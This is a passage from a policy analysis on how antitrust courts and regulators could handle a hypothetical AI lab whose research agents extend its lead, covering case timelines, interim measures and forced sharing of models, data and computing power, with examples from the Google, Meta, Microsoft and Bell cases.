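The factors also affect each other, because AI agents can use chips that human researchers would leave idle. Suppose the extra chips alone would have raised Lab A's pace by 10% and the agents alone by 50%, but together they doubled it. An expert who adds the chips first would credit them with a tenth of the total gain, while one who adds them last would credit them with half. Both calculations are correct, so the court would have to choose the one that fits the question before it. In a case about the contracts, that question is what would have happened without them. Lab A would still have had its agents, so the second calculation fits better, and it makes the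 contracts look more important.

Events inside the lab could narrow the range. If chips arrived two months late, the expert could see how much the research slowed. If some teams began using agents before others, the expert could compare their progress, as long as the early teams were not already better.

A randomised trial avoids that problem. METR ran one in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is a good reason not to rely on Lab A's staff to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

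The expert would also have to allow for outside causes. Padilla lists technological opportunities, the cost of capital and acquisitions among the things to control for in a study of research spending. If every lab sped up after someone published a new method, the expert should not attribute that part of Lab A's progress to its agents. Because the contracts would have slowed Lab B as well as helped Lab A, the expert would also need Lab B's records of experiments it postponed or cancelled for lack of chips.

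The precision a court needs depends on what the plaintiff wants. Under *Microsoft*, the government could establish a violation without calculating how much of the monopoly came from the contracts. A rival seeking damages has to separate the losses caused by illegal conduct from its other losses. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), an appeals court threw out a $600 million award, before tripling, because MCI's study had attributed all its losses to AT&T's conduct, some of which was lawful. A second jury awarded $37.8 million. Lab B could prove that Lab A's contracts were illegal and still recover very little if its expert could not separate their effect from that of Lab A's research.

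## Whether a case can finish in time

Gathering all this evidence takes years, and Lab A would keep improving its models in the meantime. Of the best-known cases against technology companies, the quickest took almost four and a half years to produce a lasting remedy, and the slowest ended after 13 years without one.

### How long past cases took

In the table, the American cases start with the complaint, and the European one starts when the Commission opened its formal investigation.

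| Case | Start | Ruling | Remedy or end | Time from start | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 13 years | None |
| AT&T | November 1974 | None; settled January 1982 | Company split up, January 1984 | 9 years 1 month | Ended 1983 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Final decree, November 2002 | 4 years 5 months | Ended 2004 |
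| Google Search | October 2020 | August 2024 | Remedies opinion, September 2025 | 4 years 10 months | Pending |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | 4 years 11 months | Pending |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | Fine and order in the same decision | 6 years 7 months | Ended 2024 |

The trials take up little of this time. In Google Search, the two sides spent almost three years exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before the trial. Eleven months after it began, the judge ruled that Google had broken the law, and he took another 13 months to decide on a remedy. The parties then disagreed about what his opinion meant, so he did not issue the final judgment until December 5, 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

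A judge can go faster. The Microsoft trial opened five months after the complaint, and the judge limited each side to 12 witnesses. But he also ordered a break-up without hearing evidence on remedies, which was one reason the D.C. Circuit threw the order out in 2001. Replacing it took another 16 months. In the Google advertising technology case, a Virginia court known for its speed took 27 months to rule on liability. Most courts are slower. The government sued Amazon in September 2023 and Apple in March 2024, and Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* describes both monopolization trials as still ahead.

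A lawsuit can affect a company long before the case ends. Five months after the government sued IBM, the company announced that it would sell software separately from its computers, which helped independent software firms grow. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced IBM's decision. A lab with exclusive chip contracts might similarly drop them once the government sued. The original Lab A has no such contracts, so a lawsuit would put less pressure on it to change.

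### How the market changed during the Google and Meta cases

Judge Amit Mehta's remedies opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes how search changed during the case. No witness at the liability trial said generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. By then, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they had previously looked up with a search engine.

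Mehta found that Google still dominated search, that no rival had taken market share from it and that no new competitor had entered. He therefore tried to stop Google from carrying its dominance into AI, and included its Gemini app in the ban on exclusive contracts. Google had asked for a judgment lasting three years and the plaintiffs for one lasting up to ten, and he chose six. He also admitted that judges are not good at predicting the future of a market.

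In the Meta case, the change in the market decided the outcome. The FTC said that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for sharing things with friends. Judge James Boasberg did not mention TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether the case could go ahead. By the time of his final opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), TikTok was Meta's fiercest rival. Looking at friends' posts by then took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching short videos much like TikTok's.

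Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the market, which left Meta with about 30% of users' time. Without YouTube, Meta's share was 54%, down from 58% in 2022, and he thought that was also too low for a monopoly.

The FTC argued that it could still seek an order if Meta had broken the law in the past and the effects continued. Boasberg disagreed, because the FTC Act lets the agency sue a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, whether or not it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

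This rule would cause the FTC less trouble against Lab A if the lead kept growing, because the monopoly would be easier to prove at trial than when the agency sued. If the lead disappeared, the FTC would lose and waste years of work, but the court would not impose a remedy that the market no longer needed. The Justice Department sued Google under a different statute, so Boasberg's reading of the FTC Act would not bind the department. But it would also struggle to persuade a judge to restore competition that had already returned.

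Some critics think these cases show that the government should usually leave fast-moving markets alone. AEI's *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025) argues that market leadership in digital industries is always temporary, citing an 8% fall in Google's share of general information searches in 2025. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market* likewise says that Google is rapidly losing share to chatbots. Both claims seem to conflict with Mehta's finding that no rival had taken share, unless they count questions put to chatbots, which he treated as outside the market for search engines. Whether or not those questions are counted, Google was still dominant almost five years after the government sued, so even a temporary lead can last a very long time.

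Both cases were on appeal at the start of December 2026. In July, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the ruling against Google but also bar the company from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that Google wants the whole ruling overturned. Both sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the judges then took four months, as they did in *Microsoft*, they would rule about six and a half years after the complaint. Google and the enforcers are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedy, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed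 Antitrust Fixes*.

In October, the FTC also pressed its appeal to revive its case against Meta (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)). Even if it wins, it will need a remedy for purchases that Meta made 12 and 14 years ago.

### What a 59-month case would mean for Lab A

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the government sues Lab A over its chip contracts when Lab A leads its rivals by three months, and the case takes 59 months, as FTC v. Meta did. Lab A makes two months of progress each month, and its rivals make one. The table uses the dates of the Meta case and compares a future in which rivals never speed up with one in which they match Lab A's pace after a year.

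| Months since the complaint | Stage of the case | Lead if rivals never speed up | Lead if rivals match the pace after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complaint | 3 months of progress | 3 months of progress |
| 13 | Judge lets the case go ahead | 16 | 15 |
| 52 | Trial begins | 55 | 15 |
| 59 | Judgment | 62 | 15 |

If rivals never speed up, they will need more than five years from the judgment to reach the level Lab A has already reached. If they match its pace, the lead stays at 15 months of progress, which takes only 7.5 calendar months to cover because everyone now moves twice as fast. By then, rivals' models might be good enough for most customers, and Lab A could win the case as Meta did.

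When the judge lets the case go ahead, the two futures differ by only one month of progress, so the government would have to commit itself before anyone knew which was coming. But it could find out before the judgment. If outside experts can estimate the lead to within three months either way, their estimates for the two futures would stop overlapping about 18 months after the complaint. That is five months after the judge's decision, so waiting for the better evidence would add five months to the lead. The rest of the case would add another 41.

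The government would also probably sue later than this, because a three-month lead is unlikely to give Lab A market power. If it sued at the end of the second year, the lead would grow from 27 months to 86 by the time of the judgment. But if rivals closed a tenth of the gap each month through hiring and copying, the lead would never pass ten months, however long the case took.

In both futures, Lab A would make 118 months of progress during the case, which is almost ten years' worth at the old pace. The models and contracts in the complaint would be long out of date. A useful order would have to cover products that did not exist when the government sued, as Mehta's did by including Gemini.

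### Faster procedures

Authorities can sometimes act without waiting for a case to end. They can ask for temporary orders, and Britain and the EU can designate a company for special rules without proving it did anything wrong. The table gives the main legal test for each procedure and how long the procedure takes.

| Procedure | Main test | Time | Misconduct needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preliminary injunction | Likely to win at trial; irreparable harm likely without the order; fairness and the public interest favour it | Weeks to months | Yes |
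| US preliminary injunction sought by the FTC | Likelihood of winning, weighed against the effects on the company and the public | Weeks to months | Yes |
| EU interim measures | An infringement at first sight; urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition | About four to six months in the two modern cases | Yes |
| UK interim measures | Reasonable suspicion of an infringement; urgent need to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest | No fixed limit | Yes, at least suspected |
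| UK strategic market status | Substantial and entrenched market power; strategic significance | 9 months, or 12 with an extension | No |
| UK market investigation | A feature of the market harms competition | 18 to 24 months, then up to 10 for an order | No |
| EU gatekeeper, by user numbers | Size and user thresholds, met for three years | 45 working days after the company's notification, then 6 months to comply | No |
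| EU gatekeeper, after an investigation | An important gateway with an entrenched position, or one that will foreseeably become entrenched | Target of 12 months, then up to 6 to comply | No |

#### Preliminary injunctions

An American judge can issue a preliminary injunction to keep things as they are until trial. The usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), requires the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely. The FTC's statute does not mention irreparable harm, which makes its task somewhat easier, though companies argue that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling about a labour agency requires the FTC to meet the stricter *Winter* test. The procedure is quick in merger cases. In July 2022 the FTC asked a court to stop Meta from buying Within, and the judge ruled in January 2023.

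Early orders against monopolists are rarer and can be overturned on appeal. In October 1997 the government complained that Microsoft was breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows 95. Seven weeks later, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in June 1998, partly because the judge had not warned Microsoft that he was considering it.

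The original Lab A could defeat any request of this kind. Even in an urgent case, the government has to show that it is likely to win at trial, and it cannot do so if Lab A has only done research. A rival that sued would have the same problem, and would normally also have to put up money to cover Lab A's losses in case the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

If Lab A had agreements paying chip suppliers to turn Lab B away, an injunction would be much more realistic. A judge could suspend those agreements within a few months while the case continued. This would help most if the agreements were delaying Lab B's own automation.

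#### Interim measures in Europe

The European Commission has used its modern power to order interim measures only twice. In 2019, less than four months after opening its investigation, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying terms that encouraged makers of modems and television boxes to buy its chips exclusively. The other order, in June 2026, concerned AI assistants on Meta's messaging service WhatsApp.

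In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on rival AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people could message through WhatsApp's tools for businesses. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant as the only one available. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the European Commission thought was too high to make any practical difference. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) orders Meta to restore the earlier free terms within five working days.

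In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the Commission's competition chief said the order was urgent because authorities had sometimes acted too slowly against technology companies, and the market might have tipped towards Meta before the investigation ended. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal, and complained that European businesses which pay for the service would be subsidizing OpenAI and other large companies.

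The order came about six months after the investigation opened and almost eight after Meta announced the ban. That is very fast for competition law, but Lab A's lead would grow by six months during an investigation that long. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that interim measures are also closely linked to the main investigation of an alleged abuse. The Commission accused Meta of closing a service that had been open to others. It might argue the same if Lab A suddenly withdrew a model that Lab B's products relied on, but the argument would be much harder to make if Lab A had never offered the model to anyone.

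Ribera emphasized that the Commission was only asking Meta to go back to what it had been doing until January. A similar order would be hard to apply to Lab A, because the only earlier practice it could return to that would help Lab B is slower research. An order that left Lab A's research alone would let its lead keep growing.

Britain's test for interim measures is easier to meet, because the authority needs only a reasonable suspicion of an infringement and a risk of significant damage. But the authority must still suspect an abuse or an unlawful agreement, and Lab A's research is neither.

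#### Designation and market investigations

The British and EU powers that do not depend on misconduct suit Lab A's case better, but they take longer. The UK authority began investigating Google's position in search in January 2025 and designated it in October, close to the nine-month limit. Its first rule about Google's use of publishers' content in AI followed in June 2026, almost 17 months after the investigation began. If the authority took as long with Lab A, starting when the lead was 15 months, the lead would be almost 32 months when the first rule took effect.

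A broader order after designation needs another investigation of up to nine months, and the authority then has four months to write the order. Extensions can add more time. A market investigation is no quicker, and companies can delay the remedy. The government's competition officials referred BAA's airports for investigation in March 2007, and the order to sell came two years later. BAA fought it in court and did not complete the sale of Stansted until February 2013.

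The EU's 45-day deadline for designating a company applies only after the company has had high user numbers for three years. If Lab A had enough users from the start, the Commission could designate it early in the fourth year, and most of the duties would apply about six months later. The Commission can avoid the three-year wait by designating a company that will foreseeably become entrenched. But it must investigate first, which takes about a year and could take longer because the 12-month limit is only a target.

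None of these procedures is both fast and available when a company isn't suspected of misconduct. Authorities can get temporary orders within months, but only if they can point to a suspected violation. Under procedures that don't require a violation, they usually have to show that the company's power is entrenched or soon will be. This is hardest to show in the first year or two of a lead, when acting would do the most to limit the lead.

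### The cost of acting too early

Speed also increases the risk of a mistake. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the law professor Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should worry more about condemning good conduct than about missing bad conduct. He reasoned that high monopoly profits attract competitors, who eventually correct the second mistake, but competition does not correct a bad precedent. His argument fits most markets better than Lab A's, because if faster research keeps competitors from ever catching up, the market will not correct the mistake of leaving Lab A alone.

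But recent leads in AI have not lasted long. Anthropic led one of the main indexes in early September 2026, and Google had overtaken it by the end of October. An authority that imposed limits on Anthropic in September would have been protecting customers from a lead that disappeared within eight weeks. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in a 2025 speech quoted by The Daily Economy that rules made early in an industry's life can limit the direction of innovation for every company in it.

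Early decisions can also take years to reverse. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Meta's Facebook Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act. It dropped the designation in April 2025. In June 2026, nearly three years after the designation, the EU's General Court ruled that the Act should not apply to the service, as The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026) reported.

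The harm from a mistaken order depends on what the order requires. If the Commission is wrong about WhatsApp, Meta will have lost some fees and served some extra traffic. If an authority wrongly held Lab A to the old pace for six months, Lab A would lose six months of progress and need three months at its faster pace to make up for it. Customers waiting for a better medicine or a cheaper model would also wait longer, and a court could not undo that delay.

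Suppose a temporary order would cost customers and Lab A $5 billion if the lead was going to disappear anyway, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the lead was going to last. The order is worth making if the chance of a lasting lead is more than 20%, because at 20% the expected harm it prevents (20% of $20 billion) equals the expected cost of a mistake (80% of $5 billion). An authority could therefore be much less sure than a court is at the end of a trial. But if the order prevented only $5 billion of harm, because Lab A's research continued much as before, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

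The Daily Economy's proposal to review rules regularly would reduce the harm from a mistake. An authority could, for example, make an order that expires after six months unless new evidence shows that the lead is still growing. METR took eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's speed, so a review every six months is feasible, though the result could be as uncertain as METR's was. Lab A would have a reason to look slow during each review, for example by delaying a release or moving computing power away from research for a few weeks. The authority would need continuous access to Lab A's records to notice this.

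## Making the leader share its models, research or computing power

A quick order would help only if it reduced the lead. Holding back Lab A's research would deprive customers of better models. An access remedy, which makes a company share, license or sell something to its rivals, looks more attractive because it could in principle speed up Lab B without slowing Lab A.

A court can order sharing either because the refusal to share was itself illegal or to undo the effects of another violation, such as an exclusive contract. The original Lab A has committed no other violation, so a plaintiff would have to challenge the refusal itself.

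### When American law requires a company to deal with rivals

American companies can generally choose whom they do business with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the arrangement after Highlands rejected a smaller share of the revenue. It then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the full retail price, so Highlands could not put together its own package. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company gave up sales and customers' goodwill to weaken a smaller rival.

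In *Trinko* the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its refusal did not suggest it was giving up profits to hurt anyone. Its rivals also wanted something Verizon did not sell to the public, which Scalia said existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon". Lower courts have since narrowed the exception further. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that a refusal can be illegal only if it makes no business sense apart from the harm it does to competition.

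Some plaintiffs rely instead on the essential facilities doctrine, which lower courts developed from old cases about railway terminals and power lines. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), AT&T had refused to connect a long-distance competitor to its local telephone networks. The appeals court required MCI to show that a monopolist controlled the facility, that a competitor could not reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist had refused access, and that providing access was feasible. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized this doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it.

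If Lab A keeps its best research model for itself, it is in an even stronger position than Verizon was. It has never sold the model to anyone, and no statute requires it to share. Lab B might invoke the essential facilities doctrine, but as long as Lab B is still training its own models, a judge will probably think it can duplicate Lab A's. By the time Lab B could prove otherwise, it might be close to leaving the market.

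A customer that Lab A cuts off has a better claim. Labs do sometimes cut customers off. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools. Suppose a coding company pays Lab A $100 million a year for use that costs $40 million to provide. Cutting it off loses Lab A $60 million a year in profit. If enough of the company's users move to Lab A's own coding tool to add $80 million a year in profit, Lab A comes out ahead immediately and its decision passes Gorsuch's test. If they add only $20 million, Lab A is $40 million a year worse off, and the case begins to look like *Aspen Skiing*.

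Lab A could still defend itself by showing that the customer was training a model on answers from Lab A's model, or that Lab A was short of chips and had other buyers waiting. It would also be safer if it had barred competitors from the start. In 2021 Judge Boasberg held that Facebook could lawfully refuse, as a general policy, to give its programming tools to apps that competed with it. He thought cutting off individual apps might be unlawful, but the cut-offs the FTC complained about were too old to justify an injunction.

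### When European law requires it

The EU's courts also let dominant companies choose their customers, but with wider exceptions. The strictest test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Mediaprint's newspapers had almost half of Austria's daily circulation, and it ran the country's only national home-delivery network for newspapers, which a small competitor wanted to use. The Court of Justice required the competitor to show that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from it, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that the network was indispensable. The network was not indispensable, because the small newspaper could use shops, kiosks and the post. To show that a second network was not a realistic alternative, the competitor had to prove that it would be unprofitable even for a newspaper publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

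The Court added a condition for intellectual property in *IMS Health* (2004), which concerned a map of 1,860 areas used to report German medicine sales. The company asking for a licence must intend to offer a new product that customers want, not just copy what the owner already sells. A lower EU court relaxed this condition in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had refused to share information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows, and the court accepted that it could be enough if the refusal limited technical development.

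Lab A's in-house model would fall under these tests even if Lab A had never sold it, because *IMS Health* allows a court to consider a hypothetical market for it. Lab B could also argue, using *Microsoft*, that the refusal holds back technical progress. But indispensability would be very hard to prove, since Lab A would say that any lab of its own size could train a similar model. That argument would weaken if Lab A stayed ahead for years and well-funded labs tried and failed to catch up.

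The customer that Lab A cuts off would do much better in Europe after the *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on their car's screen. Google refused to make it work with the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging points, and Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million. The Court of Justice held that *Bronner*'s requirement that access be indispensable does not apply to a platform that a dominant company developed for others to use as well as itself. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and could ask for an appropriate payment.

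A model that Lab A rents to thousands of businesses looks like a platform of this kind, so a coding company could rely on *Android Auto*. Lab B would have more trouble if it wanted access to train a competing model, since Lab A did not open its model for that purpose.

American and European judges treat a company more leniently if it has never offered the product to outsiders. This gives Lab A a legal reason to keep its best model in-house, where the model also does the most to extend Lab A's lead.

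### What Lab A could share

If a court or regulator did have the power to order sharing, it could order Lab A to let Lab B pay to use its research model, or to give Lab B the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run it), its research findings, its training data or some of its computing time. The table covers the practical side of each order.

| What Lab A shares | How long it stays useful | How to set the price | How to check quality |
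|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the research model | Until Lab A's next model | Running cost, with or without a share of research costs | Give both labs' researchers the same tasks and compare results and delays |
| Weights | Until Lab A's next model | A fee based on development costs, since there is no market price | Run the copy on Lab A's own tests |
| Research findings | Until Lab B would have found them itself, perhaps a few months | The cost of writing them up, or a royalty | Have outsiders repeat the results from the documents alone |
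| Training data | Until Lab B's models can solve most of the problems | The cost of copying, or a share of the cost of making it | Compare it with what Lab A's researchers use |
| Computing time | Several years, until the chips are obsolete | The market rent | Count the hours and test the speed |

#### Use of the model

At the end of the first year in the original example, Lab A leads by 15 months of work at the old pace and moves twice as fast as Lab B. If the research model makes Lab B just as fast, the lead stays the same, but Lab B needs only seven and a half months to reach Lab A's present level, instead of 15. This is optimistic, because Lab B would also have to learn how to organise research around the model. If its pace rose only halfway to Lab A's, the lead would still grow by half a month each month.

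Lab B's researchers would have to send their ideas and code to a model run by Lab A, their main competitor. A court would therefore need to stop Lab A from reading them.

Setting the price is also difficult. Suppose an hour of use costs Lab A $4 to provide, and Lab A could have made $6 in profit by using the chips itself. A price of $4 would cover the running cost, but Lab A would need $10 to be as well off as if it had refused. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, allowed a telephone company to charge a competitor for lost profits in this way. But if Lab A could make the $6 only because it has a monopoly, Lab B would be compensating it for lost monopoly profit.

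#### Weights

Handing over the weights would bring Lab B up to Lab A's level at once, but the lead would start again with Lab A's next model. If Lab A had to hand over new weights once a year, and they did not speed up Lab B's research, the lead would grow from zero to 12 months of progress each year and then drop back to zero. It would grow more slowly if Lab B used the model for research as effectively as Lab A did. This order would help Lab B more than any other, but it would also be the hardest to undo. If Lab A won on appeal, nobody could be certain that Lab B had deleted every copy.

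#### Research findings

Stucke and Ezrachi point out that several companies can use the same personal data without using it up. The same is true of research, since Lab A can tell Lab B about a better training method and still use the method itself.

How much a publication order helps depends on how long Lab A can wait before publishing. In the earlier example, Lab B picks up a tenth of the gap each month through hiring and copying, and the lead never passes ten months of progress. If immediate publication let Lab B pick up another tenth each month, the limit would fall to five months of progress. With a three-month delay, it would be eight. A six-month delay would make the order useless, because Lab B is about five calendar months behind Lab A and would already know everything in the documents.

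Lab A would also decide how well to explain its methods. The European Commission had this problem after it ordered Microsoft in 2004 to give competitors technical information. In 2006 it fined Microsoft €280.5 million because the documents were still incomplete. Microsoft at first wanted 2.98% of a competitor's product revenue for the information alone, and did not accept a flat fee of €10,000 until October 2007. A similar delay of three and a half years would matter more in AI, because training methods change much faster than server software.

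#### Training data and computing time

In reinforcement learning, a model learns most from problems that it solves only some of the time. Lab A's newest problems may be too hard for Lab B's model, while problems that Lab A used a year ago may suit it well. Sharing old training data could therefore help Lab B repeat Lab A's earlier progress faster, with little disadvantage to Lab A, but it could not take Lab B much further.

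Computing time is easy to measure and has a market price, but sharing it leaves Lab A with less for itself. Suppose both labs start with the same number of chips, Lab A gets twice as much research as Lab B from any given number of chips, and progress rises with the square root of computing power. If Lab A has to rent a quarter of its chips to Lab B, the lead still grows by about 0.6 months each month. Lab A would have to give up 60% of its chips before the lead stopped growing. An order to share chips would be easiest to justify if Lab A had used illegal contracts to keep chips from Lab B, since it would return some of what Lab B had lost.

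### Bell's patents

The best evidence on making a leading laboratory share its inventions comes from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, which invented the transistor. The government sued in 1949, accusing the Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell settled in January 1956. It kept its monopoly but had to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, without royalties and its future patents at reasonable rates.

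To measure the effect of the free licences, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents that were from the same year and field and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so if the free licences helped them, citations of Bell's patents should have risen relative to citations of the matched patents.

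They rose, and the increase lasted. In an earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase at 17% and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. Tech Policy Press' *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* gives 12% and credits the licences with helping to start the computer industry.

But Watzinger and colleagues found the increase only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still made the equipment and owned most of the telephone companies that bought it, so a newcomer with a free licence had few customers. Bell kept its telephone monopoly until the break-up of 1984. Similarly, if Lab A had to share its methods, other companies might use them to make better robots or medicines while Lab A's position in AI models hardly changed, particularly if it also controlled much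 of the computing power.

Patents were also easier to share than Lab A's research would be. Anyone could already read Bell's patents, and the decree let people use them for free. Even so, documents alone did not always teach companies how to make an invention. When Bell licensed the transistor in 1952, it charged companies $25,000 in advance and ran a course to teach their engineers how to make it.

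### The Google Search remedy

The largest current experiment with forced sharing comes from the US case against Google. The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) gives approved rivals, called "qualified competitors", three kinds of help.

- Google must provide basic information about every page in its search index, such as its address, when Google last visited it and how likely it is to be spam. The price is marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it.
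- Google must also share, at marginal cost, the user data behind two systems that help it rank results. It has to do this at least twice, and the court will decide the exact number.
- For five years, competitors can buy Google's search results to show their own users, on financial terms no worse than any other buyer gets. In the first year they can do this for at most 40% of their American searches, and the limit then falls so that they have to improve their own search engines.

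In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta justified the data sharing as a way to take away what Google had gained by breaking the law. Google's exclusive contracts had brought it far more searches than its rivals received, and it had used the data from those searches to improve its results. When Google complained that the price of search results would hurt its revenue, he answered that the revenue it expected came from its illegal conduct. A judge could not give the original Lab A that answer, because its profits come from lawful research.

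Google does not have to reveal "algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs". (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots.) A similar exclusion in a case against Lab A would cover almost everything Lab B needed. The right to buy search results is also limited to searches by people, but Lab B would want access mainly for its AI agents.

Setting up the data sharing has been slow. A five-member technical committee has to advise on nearly every detail, including which companies qualify. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the committee's first months. The court appointed three members in January 2026, but they did not finish signing their contracts until the end of March. On April 2 the enforcers asked Google for an interview with an employee who understood data security, and more than a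 month later Google still had not named one. The enforcers expected competitors to receive data in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest".

Google then also wanted to see all the confidential information from other companies that the committee had considered. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29, Mehta limited its access mostly to information the committee had relied on, because companies might otherwise stop talking to the committee. The US Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) from August shows that the two sides had agreed on rules to propose to the court about where the committee's members and staff could work afterwards, but were still working out who would pay if someone sued them.

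The sharing has so far produced no evidence of more competition, but the remedy has not necessarily failed. Mehta expected the preparations to take a year and allowed for that in the six-year term, and restrictions on Google's contracts have applied since February. In the original example, however, a similar delay would add a year to Lab A's lead.

Critics also doubt the terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, thinks the judge cut back the government's proposals so much that the data sharing may be ineffective. But Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedy can succeed even if Google remains the largest search engine. By that standard, an order against Lab A might be worthwhile if it kept Lab B in business, even a year behind Lab A.

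Europe is trying a broader version under the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended in July 2026 with a decision on how Google must share anonymised search data, including with AI chatbots that offer search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that competitors will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique searches. So a company can appear to comply while withholding most of what its competitors need, and a regulator must understand the data well to notice.

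The licences are due to start in January 2027. Competitors must pass outside audits, but the search engine DuckDuckGo asks who will check Google's figures for costs and filtering (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). Lab A's costs would need an outside audit even more, because the lab could count research for its next model as a cost of the current one. Google has asked an EU court to suspend the order, citing privacy risks (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026).

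### Weaker incentives

Opponents of forced sharing worry most that it will reduce investment. Coniglio (2026) argues in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures* that the European order will discourage innovation in search. In *Trinko*, Scalia warned that both sides may invest less, the leader because it has to share the results and the follower because it can wait for them. He also feared that forcing competitors to negotiate would make collusion easier.

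The falling limit on Google's search results is one way to address the follower's side of this problem. To preserve the leader's incentive to invest, an order could apply only to older work, as the free licences in the Bell decree did. In the earlier example, a model that costs $4 billion and earns $1 billion a month in extra profit needs a lead of more than four months to be worth building, so Lab A would still have a reason to build it if it had to publish its methods after six months.

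Six months was also the delay that made publication useless to Lab B. The conflict is smaller if the lead is long. Suppose Lab B cannot hire Lab A's staff or copy its models, so the lead would otherwise grow without limit. If publication after six months let Lab B close a tenth of the gap between its own position and Lab A's position six months earlier, every month, the lead would stop growing at 22 months of progress. Delayed publication would therefore help rivals most where they cannot otherwise learn from the leader, which is also where the case for intervention is strongest.

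### Theft and misuse

Making the leader share a model's weights gives thieves more places to steal them from. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights. If each company that holds a copy has a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 5% with one company and about 19% with four. A smaller lab may also have weaker security than the leader.

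Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, for example so that it helps with cyberattacks. Lab A could not detect this or switch the model off.

The Google judgment deals with a milder version of the problem. To receive Google's data, competitors must meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security, and they may not sell the data without permission. Judge Mehta also required them to requalify every year, because an audit might find misuse only after the damage was done. The same conditions would make sense if an AI lab had to share its models, but a yearly check cannot undo the theft of a model's weights.

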